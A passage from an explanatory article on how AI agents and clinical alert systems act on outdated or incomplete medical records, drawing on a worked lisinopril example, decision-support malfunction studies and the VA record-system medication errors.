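# When AI agents act on outdated or incomplete records

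## How an agent gets from a record to an action, and how the record can fail it

A retrieval-grounded agent is an AI system that looks up outside records or documents, bases its decisions on them and can act through software tools. It usually runs on a large language model, a program that reads the retrieved material and writes out what to do next. In medicine, such an agent might answer patients' messages, book a test or renew a prescription. It works from source records rather than by examining the patient. A source record is any stored item the agent relies on, such as a medication list, a table of drugs, a treatment guideline or a laboratory result. The patient's situation may have changed since a record was written, or the writer may have left out something the present decision needs.

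Developers call the lookup technique retrieval-augmented generation. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) explains that the technique is attractive in medicine because guidelines and drug information keep changing after a model's training has ended, and retrieval gives the model recent information without retraining. The retrieved material can include clinical guidelines, research papers, hospital protocols and patients' electronic records. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) warns that retrieving a text does not guarantee that the text is relevant, that the model's output is faithful to it, or that the result is safe. An agent with retrieval can also still be out of date if the records it retrieves are.

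### One renewal request, step by step

In an invented example, a 68-year-old woman has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for years on her family clinic's prescription. On 3 March her lips and tongue swell. A hospital cardiologist recognizes angioedema, a known and sometimes dangerous reaction to drugs of this type, tells her not to take lisinopril again and puts her on amlodipine, which works differently. She fills a two-week prescription at the hospital pharmacy. On 12 March she writes to the clinic through its app that she is running low on her blood-pressure tablets and would like more. An agent handles the clinic's renewals, and the hospital's letter does not reach the clinic until 24 March.

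The agent first has to turn her message into a search query. "Blood-pressure tablets" is not a drug name, so the agent looks in the clinic's medication list, finds lisinopril 10 mg marked as active, and uses that name in its other searches. The entry is outdated, and no search for lisinopril will lead the agent to amlodipine. Filters in the query can also exclude relevant facts. Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints*, the documentation for a hospital-record interface, advises software with a patient-safety purpose not to query allergies by status, which is an optional field. An agent that requests only "active" allergies could miss one with no recorded status.

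Retrieval comes next. In the standard design that Kim and colleagues describe, practitioners choose the documents beforehand, and software splits them into passages and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The software then turns the query into a vector and fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to it. For structured data such as laboratory results, an agent will more often use an exact lookup. Either way, the search covers only the connected stores, and on 12 March the cardiologist's letter is in none of them. Such gaps are ordinary. The Spanish study *Discrepancies in Electronic Medical Prescriptions Found in a Hospital Emergency Department* notes that no single, corroborated source holds all of a patient's medication. The vector store is also a copy, so if the clinic revised its renewal protocol last week and nobody has rebuilt the store,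 the search returns the old protocol.

The software then ranks what it has found, typically by cosine similarity. For a query vector *q* and a passage vector *p* the score is

(*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖),

which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. No term in the formula represents a date. A 2019 protocol and its 2026 replacement, written in mostly the same words, will get nearly the same score, and the older one may come out ahead because its phrasing happens to sit nearer the query. Only the top *k* passages go on to the model (Kim and colleagues used 16), so a current passage just below the cut-off might as well not exist. Designers can bring time back into the ranking, but they have to add it deliberately.

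The model then reads the records it received. The medication list has lisinopril as active, which doesn't establish that she takes it, although that is the obvious reading. HL7's *Resource MedicationStatement*, a page of the FHIR standard for exchanging health-record data, distinguishes an order for a drug, the supply of it, the patient's actual intake, and somebody's report that the patient takes it. The report results only in "a belief that the patient is, has, or will be using" the drug. An active entry at the clinic may mean only that a doctor once ordered lisinopril and nobody has closed the order.

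The agent then decides whether to renew the prescription. Suppose the clinic's protocol allows a renewal if the patient has had a visit and a normal kidney and potassium test within the past year, and has no allergy to the drug. She came in last October, her blood test was normal eight months ago, and her allergy list has no entry for lisinopril. The record meets all three conditions, but it meets the third only because the clinic has not yet heard about the swelling, so the agent has treated a missing entry the same way as a normal test result.

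The agent acts by making a tool call, a structured request to the prescribing software that gives the patient's number, a drug code, a dose, a quantity and a pharmacy. The code comes from the drug dictionary, the table of drug names and codes that the software uses to recognize a medicine. This table can also be out of date. The request has a field for the dose but probably none for "could not confirm that she still takes it", so any doubt that arose when the agent read the record is lost. The prescribing software may run an allergy check before it accepts the order, but it consults the same allergy list the agent used, so it misses the reaction too.

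The written order, dated 12 March, goes into the chart and to the pharmacy. Any person or agent who opens the chart the next day finds a new prescription for lisinopril. Soon there is also a matching dispensing record, which shows that a pharmacy supplied the medicine but not the clinical reasons or test results behind it. The original entry was nine days out of date, but two newer entries based on it now appear to confirm it.

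### Stale, incomplete, wrong and contradictory records

In this case, an outdated medication list combined with a gap in the allergy list. Record failures come in four kinds, which call for different checks.

- A *stale* record was correct when written but no longer matches the facts. The Dutch study *Medication-Related Problems in Liver Transplant Recipients in the Outpatient Setting* gives the example of hydrochlorothiazide, another blood-pressure drug, which a hospital chart still had as active medication although the patient no longer needed it.
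- An *incomplete* record lacks a fact the decision needs, whether or not the gap is visible. In the same study some patients took blood-pressure drugs from their general practitioner that the hospital chart did not contain.
- A *wrong* record was never correct. A clerk enters amlodipine 10 mg where the doctor prescribed 5 mg.
- *Contradictory* records cannot all be true. One chart has both lisinopril 10 mg and lisinopril 20 mg as the patient's only current daily dose.

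Health data researchers use similar terms. The review *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments* (2024) distinguishes currency, completeness and correctness. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* lists those three and concordance, which means that data elements agree with one another, as when a prescription fits the diagnosis. *A basic model for assessing primary health care electronic medical record data* adopts two older definitions. Completeness is the proportion of observations about the world that are recorded, and correctness is the proportion of recorded observations that represent the true state of the world.

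Calculating either proportion requires comparing the record with the true state of the world, which an agent does not know. The agent can find contradictions by comparing entries within the record, and it can find gaps that leave a visible blank. To detect outdated entries, errors and invisible gaps, it usually needs outside information, such as another source, a new test, or the patient's own account.

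In *Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden*, Hammar, Mzil and Eiermann (2022) had interviewers check pharmacies' printed lists with 327 patients. Of the 2,567 prescriptions listed, 10% were no longer current, 9% were duplicates and 3% had the wrong dose. About a third of the patients took at least one prescription drug that was not on their list. In the drug group that includes lisinopril, about 4% of entries were non-current and 11% were duplicates. A "wrong dose" could be stale or wrong in the sense above, since the categories did not separate doses that had changed from typing errors. Patients can also misremember, and Sweden has since replaced the register behind the lists, so the figures are better evidence that these failures occur than of how common they are today.

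The Swedish lists left out non-prescription medicines, which 55% of the patients said they used. Ibuprofen was a common one. It can raise blood pressure and work against drugs like lisinopril, so it matters when those prescriptions are renewed. But a list that covers only prescriptions has no empty field to show that ibuprofen is missing.

### When a fact was true and when someone recorded it

Database researchers distinguish between two times for a fact. *Proposed Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Clifford and colleagues, 1993) defines *valid time* as when the fact is true in the reality that the database models, and *transaction time* as when the fact was stored. *Temporal Databases* (Snodgrass and Ahn, 1985) gives the example of Merrie, a university teacher who gets a retroactive promotion. If someone enters the promotion between October and January, the database may give different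 answers in those two months about her rank on the day her colleague Tom arrived. Conventional databases do not preserve the difference between valid time and transaction time, because they hold only a snapshot and each update overwrites the previous one.

The two times determine how long a record is stale. If a fact holds from *v*₁ until *v*₂ (its validity interval), and the record is updated to show that the fact has ended only on date *r*, the record is stale from *v*₂ to *r*. For the clinic's lisinopril entry, *v*₂ is 3 March and *r* is 24 March at the earliest, so for at least three weeks a renewal would rest on a fact that no longer holds. On 12 March the medication list looks the same as it did on 2 March, when it was correct.

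The newest entry is not always the most current, either. Supersession means that a later fact or recommendation cancels and replaces an earlier one, and "later" has to refer to valid time. Suppose the clinic updates the chart from the cardiologist's letter, and then on 1 April a clerk scans in a hospital summary from the previous autumn that lists lisinopril. The summary now has the latest recording date, so an agent that simply uses the latest item goes back to lisinopril. Guidelines have the same problem, because a publication date shows at best when a recommendation began to apply, not when it stopped.

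Record systems can store both times. The FHIR medication statement has one field for the period when the patient takes the drug and another for the date when someone asserted it. HL7's *Resource AllergyIntolerance* has separate fields for when someone identified the allergy and when the entry went into the system. Software often generates the entry date automatically. But all of these fields are optional, so an agent may find one date and not know what it refers to, or find no date at all.

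### Why an empty allergy field does not mean "no allergies"

The allergy condition passed in the example because of a convention that Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named the closed-world assumption. Under this convention, one treats a simple positive statement as false if the database offers no proof of it. Reiter illustrates this with an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not connect them. Under the opposite convention, the open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the answer unknown.

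The closed-world convention saves a lot of space, because there are far more false statements about flights than true ones. But Reiter noted that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". He thought most applications met this condition, and an airline does, since it draws up its own timetable. A clinic's allergy records may not meet it, because the clinic has to find out what its patients are allergic to, and sometimes it finds out late or never.

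Health-data standards treat "none" and "nothing recorded" as different facts. HL7 distinguishes between a statement that the patient has no known allergies, a statement that nobody has reviewed them (it provides a code for "not asked"), and a record that omits allergies. In Oracle's interface, "no known allergies" has its own code and an empty result means "not asked", so software that treats an empty result as "none" misreads it. *Quality statement 4* from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, has clinicians record "drug allergy", "none known" or "unable to ascertain" rather than leave the entry blank. *Allergies and adverse reactions*, from Australia's college of general practitioners (RACGP), asks practitioners to verify with the patient before recording that there are no known allergies.

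An explicit "no known allergies" is much better evidence than a blank, but it can become outdated. The invented patient's chart might contain one from 2015 that would have been accurate until 3 March. HL7 requires whoever records a new allergy to mark the old negative statement as refuted, and Oracle's service cancels it automatically. A "no known allergies" entry made after an allergy has been recorded is harder to handle. INPS's *Allergy Safety Issue*, a notice from a British supplier of record software, reported that a "No Known Allergies" code hid every earlier allergy entry from hospital staff who opened the record. If the code was a mistake, those staff could not see the correct older entries.

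### Alert systems as a guide to agents

Software acted on stored patient data long before language models. Clinical decision support uses patient data and stored medical rules to give clinicians alerts or recommendations. A typical rule compares a new order with the allergy list and shows a warning if the order belongs to lisinopril's drug class and the list has a reaction to that class. When no warning appears, the doctor cannot tell whether the software checked a full list and found no conflict or had nothing to check. The rule also depends on the drug dictionary because it compares codes, so an order whose code is outside the rule's group will not trigger a warning.

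Many of these systems also consult a formulary, a list of drugs that an institution, insurer or program allows or covers. A hospital's formulary lists the drugs its doctors can order routinely. An insurer's lists the drugs it pays for, often at different rates. An automated renewal program may also have one, which limits what the software can prescribe. In Britain, the word also refers to the *British National Formulary*, a reference book with doses, cautions and interactions. An agent that confuses these could take an insurer's coverage of lisinopril as a sign that the drug suits the patient. An outdated insurer list can lead to a refused claim, while an outdated program list could let an agent renew a drug that the program has since withdrawn.

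The failures of these older systems are useful evidence about agents because both act on stored data about a patient they cannot observe. If the swelling is missing from the allergy list, the rule lets lisinopril through, and so does an agent that relies on the list alone. The comparison is weaker for what happens next, because a rule can only issue an alert or not. An agent might notice that the clinic's last lisinopril prescription should have lasted until May, although the patient is running low in March, and ask her for the name on the box, which would have been enough in this case. But a rule fails the same way every time, so someone who spots the fault can trace it, whereas an agent may make a plausible guess one time and ask the next. The older cases are therefore a better guide to how records go wrong than to how often an agent will act on a bad one.

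An agent that does notice a problem can abstain, which means withholding an action because the evidence does not support it. It can do this by asking, escalating or declining. Asking means questioning someone who can supply the missing fact, here the patient. Escalation means handing the case, with the reason, to a person who has the authority and information to decide it. Over-escalation means handing over a case that the agent could have settled safely, and it has drawbacks for patients too. This patient has less than a week of amlodipine left, and her request would join a doctor's queue.

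## A changed drug code that silenced a thyroid-test alert

In the lisinopril example, the allergy check gave no warning because the patient's allergy list had a gap. A check can also fail when the patient's record is complete and correct, if its rules and code tables are out of date. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) traced such a fault at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where it had suppressed reminders about thyroid tests for more than two years.

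Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, commonly makes the thyroid gland underactive and less often makes it overactive. The hospital therefore wanted patients on the drug to have a yearly blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). Its outpatient record system had a rule that showed clinicians a reminder if a patient had been on amiodarone for at least a year and had had no TSH test in the past year. *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice* (2026) reports that 17.3% of 1,306 Australian patients who started long-term amiodarone had no recorded thyroid test in the next 18 months, although some may have had a test that never reached the record.

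The rule identified amiodarone by its internal code in the drug dictionary. In November 2009 that code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

### Why the reminders faded slowly and nobody saw an error

Patients who were already taking amiodarone when the code changed kept code 40 in their records, so the reminder still appeared for them. Only patients who started the drug later had code 7099. A working rule would not have shown them a reminder during their first year on the drug, so the fault had no effect for twelve months. After that, the reminders dwindled as patients with the old code stopped taking amiodarone and patients with the new code replaced them.

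Suppose a clinic always has 100 patients on amiodarone, and each year 20 long-standing patients stop and 20 new ones start. A year after the code change, 80 patients have been on the drug for at least a year, and the rule detects all of them. After two years it detects 60 of the 80, and after three years 40. The rule misses fewer than two additional patients each month, which nobody at the clinic is likely to notice.

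The software produced no error message because it was working as programmed. It compared 7099 with 40, found that they differed, and issued no reminder, just as it did for every patient who was not on amiodarone. Doctors also saw no reminder when a patient's test was up to date, so they could not tell from its absence that the alert had failed.

Wright found the fault by accident in February 2013, while demonstrating the system for a comparison of several vendors' products. He chose the amiodarone reminder as his example, and it failed to appear for several test patients who had been on the drug for more than a year without a TSH test. The hospital fixed the rule the next day by making it accept either code. Replacing 40 with 7099 would have stopped the reminder for long-standing patients, because 7099 applied only to new prescriptions and 40 was still correct for older entries.

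Wright and colleagues estimated how many reminders were missing by fitting a linear model to daily counts from outside the faulty period, allowing for growth over time and fewer reminders on weekends. The model predicted 33,293 reminders during the faulty period, but the system produced 23,519, so about 9,774 were missing, or 29% of the expected total. Fewer patients than that were affected, since the same reminder can fire several times for one patient, and the estimate does not show how many of them went without a test.

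### Users report noisy faults and overlook silent ones

After this discovery, the team plotted the firing history of all 201 active alerts in the system and quickly spotted a problem with a reminder to order lead tests for two-year-olds. It had failed for 850 days between 2009 and 2011, although Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. Someone had added conditions on gender and smoking status to the rule, apparently by mistake, without specifying which values counted as a match, so both conditions came out false for every child. The model estimated that 176,708 reminders were lost. The team's change log had no entry for the rule since 2006, and the automatic audit log was faulty, so the investigators had to restore backup tapes to learn what the rule had contained.

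The other two malfunctions produced too many alerts. In one, a software upgrade caused about 859,000 surplus reminders within days, including advice to order a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy, and users complained at once. In the other, an outside service that sorts drugs into classes developed a database fault after a restart and began returning an empty list for the antiplatelet class, which includes aspirin. The hospital's rule accepted the empty list as correct, so for 19 days it recommended antiplatelet drugs to patients with coronary artery disease who were already taking them. The fault caused extra alerts only because this rule fires when it finds no antiplatelet drug. A rule that fires when it does find one, such as a warning against combining aspirin with another blood thinner, would have stopped firing.

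The same study included a survey of 29 chief medical information officers, the physicians who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw them at least yearly. Eighteen named changes to codes or data fields as a cause. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, but only six had found any by reviewing reports of alert performance. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The officers answered a request on a professional mailing list, and those who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to reply, so the survey shows that malfunctions also occurred outside the Brigham but doesn't give a national rate.

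*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, a follow-up by Wright, Ai and colleagues, classified 68 cases from 14 US sites. Ten arose because a new code or term was added to a dictionary and nobody updated the alert rule to match. At one medical center, doctors began prescribing Equetro, a newly approved brand of carbamazepine. A reminder to check blood levels of carbamazepine covered the older brands but not Equetro, and an analyst found the gap only after noticing a sudden dip in prescriptions for an older brand. Such mismatches also arise between record systems, as happened with wrong drug identifiers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

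In 33 of the 68 cases an alert fired when it should not have, and in 18 an alert failed to fire when it should have. This is weak evidence that false alerts are more common than missing ones, because 37 of the cases were found through users' reports, and users mostly report what they can see.

### The Oregon study

The Brigham had built its own record system, but most US hospitals buy theirs. In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) looked for the same problem at Oregon Health & Science University, which uses software from the vendor Epic. They examined how often each of 226 still-active alert rules had fired over about five years, a total of 8,300 alert-months (an alert-month is one rule active for one month). An expert inspected a graph of each rule's firings for changes that did not fit the rule's history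 or purpose. The team then searched edit histories, work logs and change notices and questioned staff to explain each anomaly.

The expert found 21 anomalies. Eight were the expected result of intended changes, four were malfunctions, and the team could not explain the other nine. Neither the hospital's analysts nor its users had noticed any of the malfunctions.

One of them came from an edit to the hospital's formulary list. The hospital wanted every order for enoxaparin, a blood thinner, to go through a standard set of orders that recorded which clinician was managing the treatment. Its staff put a dummy enoxaparin entry on the list and wrote an alert that fired when a doctor selected it. Doctors did not see the real entry, which the pharmacy needed for its own processes. During routine maintenance, the pharmacy's staff created a new list with the real entry in place of the dummy. Doctors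 could still order enoxaparin, but the alert no longer fired because it was tied to the dummy entry.

For several years the alert fired 60 to 100 times a month, and then the count dropped to fewer than ten. It still fired sometimes because some doctors had saved the dummy entry in their personal lists, so anyone who checked only whether it fired would have concluded that it worked. The paper dates the drop to May 2015 and the list edit to July, which cannot both be right if the edit caused the drop. Even so, the pharmacy's specialists did confirm the error.

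The other three malfunctions also began with routine maintenance that was either done or missed. An alert about giving flu vaccine before discharge stayed off for two seasons because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave. An alert about missing height measurements, which matter for chemotherapy doses, stopped when the hospital retired the department code it depended on. An alert about antiplatelet drugs fired about twice as often after a direct edit that should have made it fire less, and nobody could explain why.

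Kassakian (2016), in *Clinical Decision Support Malfunctions*, the thesis behind the paper, adds that leaving the flu alert switched on would not have helped. Each season's vaccines have new identifiers, so last year's list would have matched none of them. The hospital sent analysts more than 200 notices a month about changes elsewhere in the system, and each analyst had to judge which ones mattered. The software overwrote the old version of a rule at each edit, which made faults hard to trace years later. In two cases, staff had built or were building a new alert without knowing that an older one for much the same purpose existed and had nearly or completely stopped firing.

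Four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months is about one a year for a hospital with 200 rules. The true rate is probably higher, since some of the nine unexplained anomalies may have been malfunctions and some kinds of fault don't show up on a graph.

### How firing-rate monitoring works, and what it misses

Besides inspecting graphs by eye, Kassakian and colleagues tried control charts, a method from industrial quality control. The analyst works out an alert's average monthly count and draws limits three standard deviations above and below it. For counts of independent events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average. If an alert fires 100 times a month on average, the standard deviation is 10 and the limits are

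100 ± 3 × √100, or 70 and 130.

A month with 85 firings is within ordinary variation, but a drop to 8 should be investigated. The Oregon team also looked for two out of three consecutive months more than two standard deviations from the average on the same side, eight consecutive months on one side of the average, and six months of steady rise or fall.

The method works badly for rare alerts. If an alert fires four times a month on average, the standard deviation is 2 and the lower limit is 4 − 6 = −2. A count can't fall below zero, so the alert can stop firing without crossing the limit. The test for two months out of three doesn't help either, because it requires counts more than two standard deviations below the average, and zero is exactly two below. Only the test for a run of eight months would detect the failure, and it would take eight months to do so.

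Slow drift is also hard to catch. An alert that starts at 100 firings a month and loses two each month will take 15 months to reach the lower limit of 70. The run-of-eight rule will probably reveal the decline earlier if the analyst keeps the original average. If the analyst recalculates the average every month from the latest three months, it falls along with the counts and the chart may continue to look normal. A real decline can also have innocent causes, such as doctors prescribing less amiodarone.

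A rule that was broken from the start has no period of correct firing to compare with. If it should fire 100 times a month but has fired about 60 times since its launch, its limits will be roughly 37 and 83, and every month will look normal. This is a large gap in detection, because 37 of the 68 malfunctions in Wright and colleagues' taxonomy were present from the rule's first day in use.

In Oregon, 154 of the 226 rules had a history steady enough for control charts. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 anomalies the expert had seen among those rules, which the paper reports as a sensitivity of 95%. That figure measures agreement with the expert, not success at finding malfunctions. The charts also flagged 44 rules that had looked normal to the expert, and the team did not investigate those. Three of the 62 flagged rules were confirmed malfunctions. The flu alert was not among them because its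 seasonal pattern ruled out a control chart.

More recent work has concentrated on noisy alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at the Mayo Clinic that screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupt clinicians and ranked them by how often staff dismissed them. This can reduce the burden on staff, but it cannot find an alert that has stopped appearing. The results also show that prompting staff to update a record may achieve little. In six months, staff took no action on 98% of the alerts about unverified allergies and 99% of those about unverified home medications. This was partly because the alerts could reach a doctor before the nurse or pharmacist had done their part, so the figures don't mean that the lists stayed unverified.

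### How often drug tables change

*Revising the National Drug Code Format and Drug Label Barcode Requirements* (2026), a final rule from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), changes all the drug codes the agency assigns from 10 digits to 12 on 7 March 2033. For three years after that, labels may carry either format, and software will have to recognize both as the same code. Alert rules that compare digits exactly would repeat the amiodarone failure on a much larger scale.

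The current formats already require conversion. Insurers and many other users pad the 10-digit code to 11 digits, which could have made two manufacturers' codes identical once FDA began to issue longer manufacturer codes. In FDA's example, 10010-001-01 and 100100-001-01 belong to different manufacturers, but both become 10010000101 when the first is padded and a system drops the hyphens. The 12-digit format avoids this collision. The change is also safer than the one at the Brigham, because it follows a fixed rule (add zeros at the front of the short segments) and hospitals have seven years' notice. However, FDA's *National Drug Code Format*, a guide to the change, notes that it leaves the 11-digit billing format as it is, so some conversion may continue.

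The contents of drug tables change much more often than the format of the codes. *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings* (2026), a study of the regulator's most serious drug warnings, cautions that its own list could go out of date rapidly because manufacturers' labels change continuously, and that some labels are themselves behind. Published update schedules vary:

- The US hospital group Parkview Health updates the drug libraries in its infusion pumps every other month, according to *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* (2023). About 75% of the pumps typically have the new version within 72 hours, so for a few days two versions are in use on patients.
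- Sweden's drug formulary for children publishes updates weekly, but each region must accept a major new version before its record system uses it, as *The Swedish National Formulary for Children ePed* (2024) explains. Two regions can therefore work from different versions.
- In the Netherlands, *A practical assessment protocol for clinically relevant P-glycoprotein-mediated drug-drug interactions* (2024) plans a monthly screening of newly marketed drugs for one type of interaction.

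These schedules suggest that delays of days to months are normal even in well-run programs. They don't show how many hospitals' tables are out of date at a given moment. An expert panel in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (2026) lists inaccurate drug libraries as a persistent problem with the pumps but gives no rate.

Faster updates would not solve everything, since an update can itself break a rule. Varenicline tablets help people stop smoking, and in 2021 the FDA approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. One healthcare organization had an alert that suggested treatment for smokers who were not already receiving any. When the spray entered the drug database, the software automatically added it to the list of smoking treatments, because the list included drugs by ingredient, regardless of how patients take them. *Clinical decision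 support malfunctions related to medication routes* (2022) reports that the alert then failed to appear for smokers who used the spray.

An agent that reads a formulary directly will also meet entries that even staff find unclear. *Formulary Reconciliation* (Martino, Stevens and Park, 2024) describes a review at UC San Diego Health of 880 medications whose formulary entries had restrictions or other qualifiers in free text. Staff had applied the formulary inconsistently because its wording was inconsistent.

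### How much silence from a check is worth

An agent that sends an order to the prescribing software and gets no warning may treat this as clearance. How much the lack of a warning lowers the chance of a problem depends on whether the check works. Suppose 5% of a certain kind of order have a problem, and a working check warns about 95% of those and never gives a false warning. If the check is working, the lack of a warning lowers the chance of a problem from 5% to about 0.3%. If the check has failed, the chance is still 5%. If there is a 10% chance that the check has failed, the chance of a problem is about 0.8%, roughly three times what the agent would estimate if it assumed the check worked.

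The most direct way to find out whether the check works is to test it deliberately on a case that should trigger it, as Wright did by accident. A hospital could keep a fictitious patient who has taken amiodarone for two years without a TSH test, and run the rule on that patient every night. This works for rare alerts and for rules that were broken from the start, because it doesn't depend on past firing rates. But the patient's prescription has to use the code that doctors' orders produce now. A test patient created in 2008 would have had code 40, so the test would have passed every night until 2013.

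Wright and colleagues recommended testing alerts in the live system after every change to them and every major upgrade. They also recommended tools that show which rules depend on a code before anyone changes it. The later taxonomy found that some organizations forbid tests in the live system, which makes it hard for them to know whether a rule that passed elsewhere works in the live system.

A check could also list the drugs it recognized and the date of the last relevant test, whether or not it issues a warning. An agent could then notice that amiodarone was on the patient's medication list but not among the recognized drugs.

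## Medication data lost between two Veterans Affairs record systems

At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to military veterans, some doctors' entries were correct in the record system where they made them but became wrong on the way to a second system. The fault lay in the link between the two systems, whereas the amiodarone alert failed because nobody had updated its rule. The errors began in October 2020, and nobody noticed them for more than two years. The fullest account is *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), a report by the VA's watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG).

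### Two systems and a shared database

In 2017 VA ordered a new record system from Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022, to replace VistA. A hospital in Spokane, Washington, switched in October 2020, and four more sites followed in 2022. 166 medical centers stayed on VistA. Veterans can use any VA site, and some spend part of the year in another state. A doctor on VistA may therefore see a patient whose latest prescriptions are in the Oracle system.

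Two channels connect the systems. The Joint Longitudinal Viewer is a read-only screen on which a clinician can see a patient's records from both. The Health Data Repository is a database of medications and allergies that other software can read, and VistA's automatic safety checks depend on it. In these exchanges a number, the VA Unique Identifier, stands for each medicine. A prescription should pass through the repository like this:

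1. A doctor at a new-system site prescribes a drug, and a pharmacy fills the prescription.
2. The new system sends the repository a message with the drug's identifier.
3. Months later, a doctor at a VistA site enters an order for the same patient, and VistA fetches the stored identifiers.
4. VistA compares the order with those drugs and with the patient's recorded allergies, and warns of interactions, allergies and duplicates.

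If the message contains the wrong number, VistA still completes the comparison, but with the wrong drug.

### How a prescription got another drug's number

Mail-order pharmacies fill about 80% of VA's outpatient prescriptions. When they processed a prescription from a new-system site together with at least one other before shipping, an error in Oracle's code could put the wrong identifier in the message, giving different medicines the same number. Patients received the right pills and the new system still showed the right drugs, but the repository's copy was wrong.

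Suppose a veteran from Spokane takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and atorvastatin, for cholesterol, and both come in one parcel. The repository stores atorvastatin's number for both. He later sees a doctor in Arizona who uses VistA and orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for an infection. This antibiotic can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding, but VistA compares it with atorvastatin twice and shows no warning about warfarin. VistA would also miss the duplication if the doctor ordered warfarin.

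A wrong number can also belong to a drug that does conflict with the new order, which produces a false warning. The fault was discovered through one of these. On 31 March 2023, a clinician at a VistA site got an interaction warning for two drugs that do not interact. Staff questioned it, and VA's specialists traced it to the link the same day. Oracle corrected the code on 7 April. As with the Boston hospital's alerts, people had noticed a false warning but not the missing ones.

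The investigation also found that the link left some medication and allergy entries missing, duplicated or wrong. On VistA, a drug that a doctor had stopped could still appear as active, and a current prescription could be absent. VA's written reply to the inspectors attributes part of this to the link's specification, which covered the dispensing of a drug but not later events, such as a doctor stopping it or the prescription expiring. The repository therefore kept showing the last status it had received. In the terms used earlier, the fact ended on date *v*₂, but nobody corrected the record, so there was no date *r*. An AI renewal pilot in Utah relies on dispensing records, which have a similar limit.

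### What the figure of 250,000 counts

VA could not determine which patients had faulty entries. It therefore classed as "at risk" everyone who had received a prescription, or had a medication allergy recorded, at a new-system site. By September 2023 about 190,000 patients had a prescription, 126,000 had an allergy entry, and 68,000 were in both groups:

190,000 + 126,000 − 68,000 = 248,000, or roughly 250,000.

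The 250,000 figure counts people who could have been exposed. It does not show how many had a wrong entry, ever visited a VistA site or came to harm. The figure is easy to misread, and VA OIG's conclusion describes these people as patients who had received care at a VistA site, which contradicts the body of the report. At a House subcommittee hearing in February 2024, the chairman, Matt Rosendale, spoke of 250,000 veterans "having these problems". David Case, the deputy inspector general, explained that these patients were at risk if they went to a VistA site (*Electronic Health Record Modernization Deep Dive*, House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2025).

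The inspectors' narrower figures cover only the mail-order error. About 120,000 patients had prescription data with wrong identifiers, and about 67,000 of them had also received prescriptions at VistA sites. The second figure is the closest available estimate of how many patients' safety checks could have gone wrong. It is imprecise because it excludes patients affected only by the other faults, and because the report does not establish that the VistA prescriptions came while the wrong identifiers were active. The inspectors also relied on VA's data without verifying them.

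### A patient who went without prednisone

A patient at the Columbus, Ohio, site, which used the new system, had a brain injury that left the adrenal glands making too little cortisol. People with this condition may take prednisone daily to replace the hormone, and a lack of cortisol can cause fainting, low blood sugar and life-threatening illness. In spring 2023 the patient entered a residential rehabilitation program at a VistA site.

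Four days before, a pharmacist there had reviewed the patient's medicines using a VistA feature that fetches data from other sites. The patient's prednisone prescription, which was about a month old, did not appear. The patient's spouse, who helped with medicines and with tasks that required memory, was not part of the conversation. On the day of admission, a nurse practitioner reviewed the list again, and the patient answered "I don't know" to some questions about what the medicines were for. According to VistA, the patient had finished taking prednisone at least three months earlier, so the nurse practitioner did not order it.

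While entering the other orders, the nurse practitioner got an interaction warning and overrode it, giving the reason "renewal of current therapy". The warning was false, but because the patient came from a site using the new system, it was also a sign that data from that site might be faulty, and nobody followed it up.

On the fifth day the patient became withdrawn, then angry, and asked for more prednisone. A nurse replied that it was not on the medication list. The patient explained that the need was lifelong, reported feeling faint, and struggled to find the prescription on a phone before handing it to the nurse. The prescription was for 10 mg each morning and 5 mg each evening. Staff called an ambulance, and the patient received prednisone in an emergency room and returned that evening. Rosendale told the hearing that staff had repeatedly denied the patient the medicine, but the inspectors'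 summary mentions a request only on the fifth day, and until then staff had omitted the drug rather than refused it.

Staff could see the missing prescription by opening another screen, the Joint Longitudinal Viewer. The inspectors do not identify which fault kept it out of VistA.

The patient was injured because staff took a missing entry to mean that prednisone was no longer needed, and so did not give it. An agent that declined to order any drug without an active entry would also have withheld it. Declining would have protected the lisinopril patient in the earlier example, who could manage for some days on the tablets she had left, but it does not protect someone whose body cannot do without the drug. Sending the case to a doctor's queue would also have left this patient without prednisone while the request waited. Asking is safer if the agent asks someone who can answer. This patient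 had trouble answering, but the spouse could have helped.

A medication order wrongly marked "inactive" can be just as misleading as a missing entry. At Columbus, nurses clicked a button labeled "complete" after reviewing a patient's medicines. This made the medication order inactive, and the software did not notify the prescribers. Before anyone caught the problem, the nurses had accidentally canceled more than 1,000 orders for nearly 550 patients, including medicines for chronic conditions.

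### Warnings, manual checks and an unsent letter

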